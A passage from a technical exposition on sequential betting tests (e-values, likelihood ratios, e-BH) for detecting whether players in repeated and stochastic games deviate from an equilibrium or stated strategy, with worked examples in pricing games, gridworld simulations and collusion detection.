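$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_i]\;\le\;\frac{\log b+C_i}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^{(1)}\,\|\,\pi_i)}.$$

Log wealth is below log *b* just before the alarm, and the final round adds at most *C*, so log wealth at the alarm is at most log *b* + *C*. By Wald's identity, the average log wealth at the alarm equals KL times the average number of rounds. Dividing by KL shows that the average number of rounds is at most (log *b* + *C*)/KL.

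In a game such as matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 0.5. In this example, one player deviates, the monitor has guessed the deviation correctly, and the threshold is 40.

| Actual play | KL | *C* | Bound on average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.0823 | 0.511 | 51 rounds |
| 60/40 | 0.0201 | 0.223 | 194 rounds |
| 55/45 | 0.0050 | 0.105 | 758 rounds |

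For 60/40, the bound is (3.689 + 0.223)/0.0201, or about 195 rounds. This is close to the true average, because wealth at the alarm is at least 40, so the average is at least 3.689/0.0201, or about 183 rounds. The threshold matters much less than the size of the deviation. Doubling *b* from 20 to 40 to cover the second player adds about 34 rounds.

Halving the deviation from 60/40 to 55/45 roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. Suppose the player chooses the first action with probability 0.5 + *d*. The monitor's wealth then rises by a fraction 2*d* when the player chooses that action and falls by the same fraction when it chooses the other. The probability of a rise exceeds that of a fall by 2*d*, so wealth grows by an average fraction of 2*d* × 2*d* = 4*d*² a round. Log wealth grows about half as fast, at 2*d*² a round, because a percentage fall lowers it more than an equal percentage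 rise increases it. Halving *d* therefore cuts the growth of log wealth to a quarter.

The same rule applies to small deviations from any strategy *P* that gives every action a positive probability. If the player follows *P* most of the time but switches to another strategy *Q* with probability ε, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\sum_a\frac{(Q(a)-P(a))^2}{P(a)}.$$

Detection time therefore grows like 1/ε² as the deviation shrinks. A player can make a deviation very hard to find by diluting it.

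### When the deviation is unknown

A monitor seldom knows the alternative in advance. It can divide its initial wealth among several alternatives, let each part grow or shrink separately, and add up the results. If alternative *k* starts with a share $w_k$, total wealth is

$$W_t=\sum_k w_k\,W_t^{(k)} .$$

The total is still a fair bet under the null, so the threshold does not change. If the player is following alternative *k*, total wealth is at least $w_k W_t^{(k)}$, so the alarm comes by the time that bet reaches $b/w_k$. This adds log(1/$w_k$) to the numerator of the bound. With five equally weighted alternatives, including 60/40, the bound rises from 194 rounds to 274.

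The monitor has to multiply each alternative's ratios across rounds and then average the products, as Gauthier and colleagues do for games with changing states. In an appendix on repeated games, they instead average the ratios within each round and then multiply. This is the same as betting on a single strategy, the average of the alternatives, and it can fail completely. Suppose the monitor suspects that a player favours one of two actions but does not know which, so it gives equal weight to 60/40 and 40/60. Their average is 50/50, which is the null, so wealth stays at 1. If the monitor averages the products instead, one of the two bets grows if the suspicion is right, and log wealth is at most log 2 lower than if all the money had been on that bet.

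If the true strategy is not on the list, a bet's wealth still grows as long as its alternative is closer to the true strategy, in KL divergence, than the null is. Its log wealth grows at a rate equal to the KL divergence from the true strategy to the null, minus the KL divergence from the true strategy to the alternative. In the earlier example, the bet on 0.6 failed this condition when the coin's true probability was 0.55.

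A monitor can also spread its money over every possible mix of actions. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, do this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of putting weights on sets of probabilities. Their motivation includes online experiments in which software should assign visitors to groups in fixed proportions, and a bug can distort those proportions. With two actions, a 50/50 null and equal weight on every alternative, the wealth after *n* rounds in which the player chose the first action *k* times has a simple form:

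$$W_n=\frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}} .$$

If the player chooses the first action in 60% of rounds, this reaches 40 after about 316 rounds, compared with 183 for a monitor that bet on 60/40 from the start. Lindon and Malek prove that the growth rate nevertheless approaches the KL divergence of the true probabilities from the null ones, whatever the true probabilities are. In their example with three outcomes, the null probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the true ones are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the test rejects the null at the 5% level after 144 observations. A bet on the true probabilities would need about 130 on average, but the 144 comes from a single simulated run and may not be typical.

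### Actions that should never occur

The detection bound requires the null to give positive probability to every action that the alternative uses (the support condition). If the player takes an action that has zero probability under the null, the likelihood ratio is infinite and the monitor rejects immediately.

Such a rejection is logically correct but often useless. In the pricing game, the stage-game equilibrium is to post Low in every round, so a single High price would trigger an alarm, even if the seller was only experimenting or somebody had recorded the price wrongly. The usual remedy is to smooth the null by mixing in a little random play:

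$$\tilde\pi(a)=(1-\beta)\,\pi(a)+\frac{\beta}{|A|},$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions. With two prices and β = 0.2, the smoothed null has each seller post High in a tenth of rounds, which is the amount of experimentation allowed for earlier. If the monitor bets on an alternative of 30% High, each High price triples its wealth and each Low price multiplies it by 7/9. A seller that really posts High 30% of the time will trigger the alarm within about 31 rounds on average, again with a threshold of 40.

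Smoothing changes the hypothesis, so a seller that always posts Low now deviates from the stated strategy by experimenting too little. A monitor that spread its bets over all alternatives would eventually flag this seller. Betting only on more frequent High prices avoids this. If the seller posts High with probability *q*, the bet multiplies the monitor's wealth on average by 3*q* + (7/9)(1 − *q*), which is at most 1 whenever *q* is at most 0.1. The test is therefore valid for any seller that experiments no more than the smoothed null allows.

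Saha and Ramdas give a general version of this protection. Their null hypothesis covers any play that stays within a distance ε of the stated strategy in each round, even if the departures depend on earlier rounds. They bound the likelihood ratio above and below so that no single action can decide the test. They also widen the alternative by ε, so ε must be less than half the distance between the two strategies to keep the hypotheses from overlapping.

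The lower cap prevents a ratio of zero, which is as damaging as an infinite one. A monitor that bet on "always High" would lose all its wealth the first time the seller posted Low, and could never raise an alarm afterwards. Alternatives should therefore give some probability to every action the null allows.

### Games with changing states

A stochastic game models settings where a player's best action depends on circumstances that its own actions help to change. It has a set of states, and the players' actions in each state determine their immediate payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Checking for equilibrium is much harder here because a deviation today changes which states the players will face later, so the monitor would need to know how the whole future would have unfolded. Gauthier and colleagues call this computationally intractable. They instead test whether players comply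 with a given policy, which is a rule that specifies action probabilities in each state.

The likelihood ratio becomes $\pi_i^{(1)}(a\mid s)/\pi_i(a\mid s)$, where *s* is the current state. Its expected value under the null is still 1 in every state, so the false alarm guarantee holds however the states evolve. The monitor needs to see the states and actions but does not need to know the payoffs or the probabilities of moving between states.

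Detection time depends on how often the game visits states in which the deviation shows. If $\mu(s)$ is the long-run share of rounds spent in state *s* under the alternative, the relevant growth rate is the average

$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_i=\sum_s \mu(s)\,\mathrm{KL}_i(s).$$

Gauthier and colleagues state the same bound as before with this average in the denominator, for a game whose first state follows the long-run distribution. Their proof assumes that the next state follows that distribution whatever has just happened, which is generally false when states persist. Suppose a market is busy half the time and quiet half the time, in spells that average 1,000 rounds, and a player deviates to 60/40 only when it is busy. With a threshold of 40, the stated bound is 389 rounds. But monitoring starts in a quiet spell half the time, and then there is nothing to detect for an average of 1,000 rounds,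 so the true average detection time is at least 680 rounds. The bound needs an additional constant that depends on how slowly the states change but not on *b*, so average detection time still grows in proportion to log *b* when the threshold is high.

### Two gridworld experiments

Gauthier and colleagues tried the test in two simulated grid games. In grid soccer, an attacker carries a ball across a 5 × 4 grid towards a goal while a defender, whose moves fail a quarter of the time, tries to take it. The researchers computed a Nash equilibrium and smoothed it with β = 0.05, so that each of the five possible actions had a probability of at least 1%. With probability ε, the deviating attacker followed a timid policy that cut its chance of moving towards the goal by 90% and made it retreat or wait instead.

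They set ε at five values from 0.05 to 0.5 and ran 150 trials at each, with a threshold of 20 and a monitor that was given the exact deviation. They report that average detection times followed the predicted 1/ε² curve. They fitted the curve to pass through the result at ε = 0.5, so the experiment tests how detection time changes with ε but not the size of the bound.

The 1/ε² rule is also only rough over such a wide range of ε. For example, when the attacker's path is clear, it advances with probability 0.96 under the smoothed equilibrium. In that state, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the KL divergence by a factor of about 36, whereas the rule implies a factor of 100.

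In the second experiment, the monitor no longer knew the size of the deviation. Three predators chased one prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and the monitor tested one predator, the suspect. Under the null hypothesis, the suspect followed a random walk, choosing each of five actions with equal probability, so the experiment tested only compliance. Under the alternative, with probability ε it instead followed a rule that favoured moves towards the prey. The monitor averaged over five candidate values of ε (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), while the true ε took seven values between 0.05 and 0.8.

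In a sample episode with a true ε of 0.6, wealth reached 30.2 after eight moves, passing the threshold of 20 for the first time. That first crossing is enough for an alarm, even though the suspect's next move, away from the prey, would have cut wealth to 8.4.

Gauthier and colleagues report that detection times again followed 1/ε². Five of the seven true values were missing from the monitor's list, so their theorem for a finite list does not cover those values. The most doubtful case is 0.05, because the nearest candidate, 0.1, is twice as large, and a bet sized for twice the true deviation has almost no average growth. Adding smaller candidates would fix this with little increase in the bound, since doubling the length of the list adds only log 2 to the numerator.

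### Earlier tests in multi-agent learning

Researchers in multi-agent learning had already built tests of this kind into the agents. In 2003, Conitzer and Sandholm introduced *AWESOME*, an algorithm that starts by playing a precomputed equilibrium and checks whether the other players are doing the same. After each block of rounds, called an epoch, it compares each player's action frequencies with the equilibrium probabilities and rejects the equilibrium hypothesis if any difference is too large. After a rejection, it looks for a best response to the others' apparent play, and it restarts if their play keeps changing.

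Conitzer and Sandholm recognised the problem of repeated testing. If epochs last 100 rounds and the algorithm rejects when a frequency is off by 0.1 or more, a player that truly mixes 50/50 fails about 6% of the time, and about 95% of such players fail at least once in 50 epochs. AWESOME therefore makes the epochs longer and the permitted difference smaller as play goes on. The epochs grow fast enough that, after any restart, there is a positive probability of never wrongly rejecting again. Conitzer and Sandholm used this to prove that AWESOME learns a best response to players whose strategies eventually stop changing, and that it reaches a Nash equilibrium when every player uses it. A positive probability is a much weaker guarantee than a false alarm rate of 5%, but it is enough for AWESOME because a false alarm only causes a restart.

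Comparing frequencies works less well when the prescribed probabilities change from round to round. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019; first published in 2015) presents a test for that case. One agent has a hypothesis that gives the probabilities of another agent's actions in each round, given the history. The test draws artificial actions from the hypothesis, scores both these and the real actions by how well they fit it, and computes a p-value from the difference in scores. Its advantage over the likelihood ratio is that it needs no alternative strategy.

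In 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 rounds each, the players drew their actions from randomly generated probabilities that changed every round. The test's accuracy was often close to 100%, but it rarely rejected wrong hypotheses when it relied on action frequencies alone, because the average frequencies of all these players converge to the same values over time. A likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem by comparing each action with the probability stated for that round.

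Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measured accuracy as the share of rounds in which the test gave the right answer. This does not show how often the test rejected a correct hypothesis at least once in the 10,000 rounds, which a monitor that acts on the first alarm would need to know. The test also does not control the probability of such a false alarm, because its guarantee is asymptotic and they recompute the p-value as play continues.

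*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) adds up 1 minus the stated probability of each observed action, subtracts an allowance for normal randomness, and signals a change of policy when the result passes a preset threshold. If the stated strategy is 50/50, every action adds 0.5, so the method cannot detect a player who chooses 60/40 or even always takes the same action.

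Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also found a limit that applies to any test based on observed play. In further experiments with agents that adapted to each other in 78 two-player games, the test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones, because the hypothesis and the true behaviour differed only in situations that never arose. Accuracy improved considerably when the observing agent chose its own actions at random and so provoked a wider range of responses. A regulator that only watches a market cannot do this. If two sellers post High in every round and each would answer undercutting with a price war, the record contains no price war, so a test of how they respond to undercutting has no data.

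## Testing whether any player could gain by deviating

A monitor can test for equilibrium using only the payoff table and the players' actions, without knowing their strategies. After each round, it calculates what each player would have earned with every other action. If one alternative would consistently have earned a player more, the players are not at equilibrium. Gauthier and colleagues turn this comparison into a bet.

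### The bet and its threshold

Take one player and one alternative action. Let $r_t$ be what the player earned in round *t*, and $r_t'$ what the alternative would have earned against the same actions by the others. The payoff difference is

$$X_t = r_t-r_t' .$$

It is negative when the alternative would have done better. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so *X* lies between −1 and 1.

The monitor picks a betting fraction λ between 0 and 1 and multiplies its wealth each round by

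$$E_t = 1-\lambda X_t .$$

If λ is 0.5, wealth rises by 20% when the alternative would have earned 0.4 more and falls by 20% when it would have earned 0.4 less.

To see that this is an e-value, note first that λ*X* is never above 1, so $E_t$ is never negative. At equilibrium, no fixed alternative does better on average, so the expected value of *X* is at least zero and

$$\mathbb{E}[E_t]=1-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X_t]\le 1 .$$

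Gauthier and colleagues assume that play follows one fixed distribution, so the inequality also holds given past play, which makes the running product a wealth process. As it stands, the proof does not cover learning agents, because their distribution of play can change over time.

The monitor runs one such process for every player and every action. It can ignore deviations that mix several actions, because a mixture earns the average of what its actions earn, and a profitable mixture must therefore contain a profitable action. As in the test of a known strategy, the threshold is the number of processes divided by the error rate:

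$$b=\frac{\sum_i |A_i|}{\alpha},$$

where $|A_i|$ is the number of actions open to player *i*. In the pricing game there are two sellers with two prices each, so an error rate of 5% gives a threshold of 4/0.05 = 80. A monitor with many players can lower the threshold if it accepts a weaker kind of error control.

### How much to stake

Suppose some player has a gap of at least η, so *X* averages −η or less for one alternative. The monitor chooses the λ that makes log wealth grow fastest in the worst case.

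The function log(1 − λ*X*) is concave in *X*, so for a given average of *X*, more variation means slower growth. The worst case is therefore an *X* that is always either −1 or +1. An average below −η would only help the monitor, so the worst average is exactly −η, which requires *X* = −1 with probability (1 + η)/2. Log wealth then grows on average by

$$g(\lambda)=\frac{1+\eta}{2}\log(1+\lambda)+\frac{1-\eta}{2}\log(1-\lambda)$$

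a round. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + η)(1 − λ) = (1 − η)(1 + λ), and so λ = η. The best worst-case bet stakes a share of wealth equal to the gap.

At λ = η, the growth is about η²/2 per round, so detection takes roughly 2 log *b*/η² rounds in the worst case. With η = 0.4, the problem is the same as telling a 70/30 coin from a fair one.

Staking too much is as dangerous here as it was with the coin. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a bet wins with probability 0.6 and the best fraction of wealth to stake is 0.2. If a gambler stakes 0.4 every time, their wealth shrinks to zero.

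Since the monitor rarely knows the gap, Gauthier and colleagues spread its initial wealth evenly over all values of λ between 0 and 1:

$$W_t=\int_0^1 \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\lambda X_s)\,d\lambda .$$

As with unknown strategies, the threshold stays the same, and the monitor has to average the products. Averaging the factors within each round would be the same as betting λ = 0.5 throughout.

The monitor could instead choose a new λ before every round, based on the payoff differences so far. This is also valid, but Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) warn in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* that early estimates rest on few observations and can make the bets too large. They propose betting less while the estimate is uncertain.

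### The pricing game

If both sellers post High in every round, each earns 0.6 per round but would have earned 1.0 by posting Low, so *X* is −0.4 in every round for that deviation. The "deviation" to High changes nothing, so its *X* is zero. Of the four processes, the two for Low therefore grow and the two for High stay at 1.

| Bet | Wealth after *t* rounds | First round with wealth of 80 or more |
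|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4 | $1.16^t$ | 30 |
| λ = 1 | $1.4^t$ | 14 |
| Uniform mixture | $(1.4^{t+1}-1)/(0.4(t+1))$ | 19 |

The boldest bet does best here because Low earns more than High whatever the other seller does, so *X* is never positive for the deviation to Low and the bet cannot lose. In the worst-case game with the same gap, *X* would be +1 in 30% of rounds, and a monitor that staked everything would be wiped out by the first such round. It would reach 80 only by winning the first seven rounds in a row, which has a probability of about 8%. The mixture avoids this risk. It does not need the gap as an input, and it raises the alarm only five rounds later than the best bet.

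### The general bound

Gauthier and colleagues prove that with the uniform mixture, the average detection time is at most

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\;\le\;\frac{12\,\big(\log b+\log(4/\eta)+\log(3/2)\big)}{\eta^2}.$$

For the pricing game this comes to about 532 rounds, when the alarm actually arrives in round 19.

The slack comes from the steps of the proof. The proof uses only the money staked at λ between η/4 and η/2, which is a share η/4 of the total and accounts for the term log(4/η). For these bets, log(1 − λ*X*) is at least −λ*X* − 2λ²*X*². Replacing *X*² by its largest possible value, 1, and averaging over the interval gives growth of at least η²/12 a round. The last round before the alarm adds at most log(3/2). Wald's identity then converts growth into time until the alarm, as it did for likelihood ratios.

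With η = 0.4, the guaranteed growth η²/12 is 0.013 a round. In the pricing game *X*² is only 0.16, and the bets in that interval actually grow by about 0.058 a round. The bets that the proof leaves out grow even faster, by up to 0.336 a round at λ = 1.

The bound is loose even for the worst-case game, where a monitor that knew the gap and bet λ = 0.4 would need between 53 and 57 rounds on average, about a tenth of the 532-round bound. Gauthier and colleagues also give a tighter bound for a known gap, 9(log *b* + log(1 + η))/η², with λ set to the smaller of η and 1/4. For the pricing game, this bound is 265 rounds, while the actual figure with λ = 1/4 is 46. Both bounds show how detection time depends on the gap and the threshold, but they are too loose for planning how long to watch a particular market.

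### Why there has to be a gap

Suppose an alternative would always have earned a player exactly η more. Wealth then grows by a factor of 1 + λη a round, and the alarm takes at least log *b*/log(1 + λη) rounds to sound. With λ = 1 and a threshold of *b* = 80, that is 441 rounds for a gap of 0.01 and 4,385 rounds for a gap of 0.001. If the payoff differences vary as much as they can, the waits rise to roughly 88,000 and 8.8 million rounds. These gaps are realistic, since the Q-learning sellers in Hartline and colleagues' simulations had a regret of between 0.001 and 0.01 a round while charging well above the equilibrium prices.

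As the gap shrinks to zero, the detection time grows without limit. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013) explain in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* that no test can avoid this, because some equilibria have non-equilibria arbitrarily close to them, and two nearly identical distributions cannot be reliably distinguished from a finite number of rounds.

However, a monitor does not have to choose η before it starts. For any fixed positive gap, betting with a small enough λ is profitable, and the uniform mixture includes that λ, so the alarm eventually goes off. The monitor needs η only to estimate how long that will take. Solving the worst-case formula for the gap gives the smallest gap the monitor can expect to find in *T* rounds, about $\sqrt{2\log b/T}$. For 1,000 rounds and a threshold of *b* = 80, this is about 0.09.

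### Experiments in a two-by-two game

Gauthier and colleagues simulated a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1 and both do better when their choices match.

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 0 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 |

The game has two equilibria in which the choices always match and one mixed equilibrium, in which Player 1 chooses 0 with probability 5/7 and Player 2 does so with probability 5/11. In the mixed equilibrium, both players are indifferent between their actions, so *X* averages exactly zero for every alternative. This equilibrium is a demanding test of the false alarm rate because the monitor's bets break even on average.

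The researchers ran the mixed equilibrium 300 times for 4,000 rounds each, with λ = 0.05 and a nominal error rate of 20%, which puts the threshold at 20. Three runs (1%) raised an alarm. They attribute this low rate partly to the small stakes. Stopping at 4,000 rounds also lowers the rate, because wealth that moves so slowly rarely has time to reach 20 by luck, whereas the 20% limit covers play that goes on forever.

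They then varied both λ and the error rate, again with 300 runs for each combination:

| False alarm rate | Nominal 20% (*b* = 20) | Nominal 10% (*b* = 40) | Nominal 5% (*b* = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.05 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| λ = 0.10 | 7.7% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| λ = 0.15 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| λ = 0.40 | 15.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |

Every rate is below its limit. Bolder bets come closer to it, since they either reach the threshold or collapse early in the run.

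In the test of detection times, Player 2 chose action 0 in ten rounds out of eleven, and Player 1 chose action 1 in 10%, 20% or 30% of rounds when 0 would have been better, which produced gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. With a gap of 0.05 and λ = 0.10, the alarm took about 775 rounds on average to go off at the 10% error rate and about 911 at the 5% rate. Calculating these times from the growth of log wealth gives 764 and 907 rounds.

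In theory, the safe choice is to set λ equal to the gap. In the simulations, however, detection became steadily faster as λ rose from 0.05 to 0.40, for every gap and error rate. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of *X*. When the gap is 0.10, *X* is zero in 80% of rounds, −0.6 in 18% and +0.5 in 2%, so the bet wins far more often than it loses, unlike in the worst case. Based on the growth rates, reaching a threshold of 80 would take about 450 rounds at λ = 0.1, 125 at λ = 0.4 and 60 at λ = 1.

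Growth is fastest at λ = 5/3. Gauthier and colleagues exclude this value because they cap λ at 1, which keeps wealth nonnegative in any game. But *X* never exceeds 0.5 for this deviation, so any λ up to 2 is safe here, and a monitor with the payoff table could check that in advance. At λ = 5/3, the monitor would need about 47 rounds.

A rule from Podkopaev and colleagues accounts for the variation. If a bet's average return per unit staked is μ and the average of its square is *s*, they stake μ/(μ + *s*), and they prove that log wealth then grows on average. For the gap of 0.10, this gives λ = 0.59. Both this stake and 0.40 would be ruinous in the worst-case game with that gap, so a monitor should stake more than the safe amount only if it has reason to think that losses will be rare or small.

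### Correlated, coarse and approximate equilibrium

The test applies unchanged to coarse correlated equilibrium, because it uses the same inequalities. For correlated equilibrium, the monitor needs a separate process for each pair of actions, one that the player takes and one that could replace it. In each process, the monitor bets only in rounds where the player takes the first action. It therefore chooses the bet after seeing the player's own action but before seeing the others'. This is valid because in a correlated equilibrium each action is a best response given that the player has been told to take it.

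The seller described earlier charges 2 on busy days and 1 on quiet days. If each day is equally likely to be busy or quiet, always charging 3 would gain 0.2 on busy days and lose 0.3 on quiet ones. The bet on that fixed price therefore loses money on average, and there is no profitable fixed price for the coarse test to detect. The correlated test has a process for replacing 2 with 3, which bets only on busy days and wins every time. With three prices there are six such replacements, so the threshold is 120. With λ = 1, the wealth of this process grows by 20% on each busy day and passes 120 on the 27th busy day, which comes after 54 days on average.

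For approximate equilibrium, Gauthier and colleagues add the tolerance ε to *X*, so the bet pays only when the alternative would have earned more than ε extra. *X* + ε can be as large as 1 + ε, so λ must be at most 1/(1 + ε) unless the payoff table allows a larger value.

The pricing game shows why a monitor needs the tolerance. If both sellers post High in a tenth of rounds as an experiment, and the monitor bets λ = 1 with no tolerance, each of those rounds adds 30% or 40% to its wealth and no round reduces it, so the alarm sounds for a given seller after about 170 rounds on average. A tolerance of 0.031 makes the bets exactly fair for such sellers. It barely weakens the test against sellers that always post High, and with λ = 1 the alarm still comes in round 14.

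### Testing whether players choose independently

The payoff test checks only the coarse inequalities, so it has no power against players who coordinate without regret, such as the two Bertrand sellers who post the same random price. The monitor can reject Nash equilibrium for these sellers only by showing that they do not choose their prices independently.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, propose mutual information between the agents' actions as a sign of collusion. If $p(a_1,a_2)$ is how often a pair of actions occurs, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the frequencies for each player alone, then mutual information is

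$$I=\sum_{a_1,a_2}p(a_1,a_2)\log\frac{p(a_1,a_2)}{p_1(a_1)\,p_2(a_2)} .$$

The KL divergence of the actual joint play from independent play with the same action frequencies is zero if the players choose independently, and log 2, or 0.69, if two players use the same fair coin flip to choose between two actions. Bonjour and colleagues report that their method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extend it to poker, where players see only part of the game state.

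An estimate of mutual information does not by itself provide a test with a known error rate, because chance alone makes it positive in almost any finite record. For two independent players with three actions each, it averages about 0.02 after 100 rounds. A monitor that recalculated the estimate after every round would also have more chances to raise a false alarm.

Podkopaev and colleagues solve both problems with a bet. The monitor takes the rounds two at a time and swaps the second player's actions between them. If the players choose independently, the swapped pairs are just as likely as the real ones. Let *c*(*x*, *y*) be any score for a pair of actions, such as 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The bet pays

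$$f=\tfrac12\big[c(x_1,y_1)+c(x_2,y_2)-c(x_1,y_2)-c(x_2,y_1)\big]$$

per unit staked, which averages zero under independence, whatever the players' strategies are. Wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ*f* after each pair of rounds.

For the two Bertrand sellers, *f* is 1 when the common price differs between the two rounds, which happens in about 86% of cases, and 0 when it is the same. With λ = 0.5, the monitor needs eight wins to pass a threshold of 20, which takes about 19 rounds on average.

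Matching prices are an easy pattern to guess. When the monitor does not know what kind of dependence to look for, it can learn the score *c* from earlier rounds. Podkopaev and colleagues do this with kernel methods, which can detect any form of dependence. The score improves as data accumulate, so the winnings from past bets understate how well the current score can do. Xu and colleagues therefore leave out each past observation in turn, rebuild the current score from the rest, and test it on the one left out. They report that sizing bets this way and treating early estimates cautiously detected dependence better than earlier betting rules.

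A test of independence cannot replace the payoff test, because if two sellers always post High, the mutual information between their prices is zero. A constant price carries no information about the other seller's price. The monitor can run both tests by treating independence as a fifth process in the pricing game. This raises the threshold from 80 to 100, and with λ = 1 the alarm still comes in round 14.

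Dependence by itself also does not indicate collusion. Hotels that all charge more on Tuesdays fail a test of independence, and two sellers who respond separately to the same past prices may fail it too. Podkopaev and colleagues' test remains valid if one player's behaviour changes from round to round, but not if both players' behaviour changes at once. For such sellers, it is better to test whether their choices are independent given what both have seen. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) develops a betting test for this kind of conditional independence, but it assumes that the observations are independent of each other, and successive rounds of a price war are not.

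### Comparison with a fixed-sample test

The test by Babichenko and colleagues needs no betting. The observer fixes a number of rounds *k*, records the frequencies of play, and checks whether those frequencies are themselves an approximate equilibrium. If they accept a gap of up to δ as equilibrium play and want to detect gaps above δ + ε, they draw the line halfway, at δ + ε/2. For coarse correlated equilibrium with *n* players and *m* actions each, both kinds of error have a probability of at most α if

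$$k>\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\big(\ln m+\ln n-\ln\alpha\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the logarithm of *nm*/α, which is exactly the threshold in the betting test.

Both tests use the same information. Babichenko and colleagues assume that the observer sees only the actions drawn from the players' mixed strategies, not the strategies themselves. Gauthier and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that this earlier test also requires knowledge of the players' joint strategy.

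The table shows how many rounds their test needs as the game grows, and how many it needs in the pricing game to detect a gap of 0.4 with error rates of 5%.

| Null hypothesis | Rounds grow in proportion to | Pricing game |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | log *m* + log *n* | 220 |
| Correlated equilibrium | *m* log *m* + log *n* | 254 |
| Nash equilibrium | log *m* + log *n* | 3,997 |

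These numbers guarantee a result for every game of that size, so they are as conservative as the bound of 532. In practice, the betting test can stop early. It raises its alarm in round 19 because the evidence is overwhelming by then, while the fixed-sample test must run until round 220.

The Nash version multiplies the players' separate frequencies together, as if they had chosen independently. If the two Bertrand sellers drew their prices independently, each would earn 0.30 a round, and a fixed price would earn 0.37. The fixed-sample test would therefore find a gap of 0.07 where the payoff bet finds none, although its guarantee does not cover players who coordinate.

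The number of actions matters little for the coarse condition. If each seller had 100 prices and the gap were still 0.4, the betting threshold would rise to 4,000, and with λ = 1 the alarm would come in round 25 instead of round 14. The fixed-sample test would need 415 rounds for the coarse condition but about 23,000 for correlated equilibrium, because it would then have to cover every rule for replacing some actions with others, and a player with *m* actions has $m^m$ such rules.

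The test by Gauthier and colleagues has a process for each pair of actions rather than for each rule. They state that its detection time grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, $m$. If the gap is the average gain per round, this cannot be true of every game, because Babichenko and colleagues prove that any test of correlated equilibrium needs at least $\sqrt{m/2}$ rounds in some two-player games.

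Their proof uses matching pennies with labels. In each round, the players choose heads or tails and both announce the same one of 10,000 labels, which has no effect on the payoffs. In one version, the players choose by independent fair coin flips, which is an equilibrium. In the other, each label secretly determines both players' choices, so the loser could have won by using the label to predict the opponent's choice. The two versions look the same until a label repeats, which happens less than half the time in 100 rounds.

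The two results are consistent if the logarithm counts only the rounds in which the player takes the action in question. In the labels game, a particular action comes up once in 20,000 rounds on average, so a process that bets only on that action is idle in nearly every round. The test by pairs is much faster when a player concentrates on a few actions. For example, two sellers that always post the same High price out of 100 would trigger it in round 39 with λ = 1.

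## Watching many players and deviations at once

The payoff test's threshold is *b* = *m*/α, where *m* is the number of wealth processes, so it rises with every extra player or action. At the 5% level, the threshold is 80 for the pricing game, but a game with twenty sellers and three prices each would have 60 processes and a threshold of 1,200.

Detection time grows far more slowly than the threshold *b* because it depends on log *b*. If the gap and the stake stay the same, raising the threshold from 80 to 1,200 makes the alarm take about 1.6 times as long. With a million processes, it would take 3.8 times as long as at 80.

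The number of extra rounds still depends on the gap. Each doubling of *m* adds log 2 divided by the growth of log wealth per round, which in the worst-case game is about eight rounds for a gap of 0.4 and about 140 for a gap of 0.1.

### Two ways to count false alarms

Each process tests its own null hypothesis, that a particular player would not gain on average by switching to a particular action. The threshold *m*/α controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. This is a strict standard, and a monitor testing hundreds of hypotheses may prefer to accept a few wrong rejections among many correct ones.

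Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a measure for this purpose in 1995. The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are wrong:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{number of true nulls rejected}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of nulls rejected})}\right].$$

If every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is wrong. The share of rejections that are wrong is then either 0 or 1, and the false discovery rate equals the probability of rejecting anything. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) applies this to monitoring many streams of data indefinitely. If no stream ever changes, the procedure described next has a probability of at most α of ever raising an alarm. Both error rates therefore protect a market in equilibrium equally well from false alarms. They differ only when some player could gain by deviating, because correct rejections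 lower the share that are wrong and so allow more wrong ones under the false discovery rate.

### The procedure with four hypotheses

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted Benjamini and Hochberg's method to e-values and called the result e-BH. The monitor ranks the *m* wealths from largest to smallest. It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th wealth is at least *m*/(*k*α), and rejects the top *k* hypotheses. With four hypotheses and α = 0.2, the thresholds are:

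| Hypotheses rejected together | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth that each one needs | 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 5 |

Suppose the wealths are 14, 11, 1.2 and 0.6. None has reached 20, so a monitor that controls the family-wise error rate keeps running. Two are above 10, so e-BH rejects both corresponding hypotheses. If the second wealth were 9 instead of 11, e-BH would reject neither.

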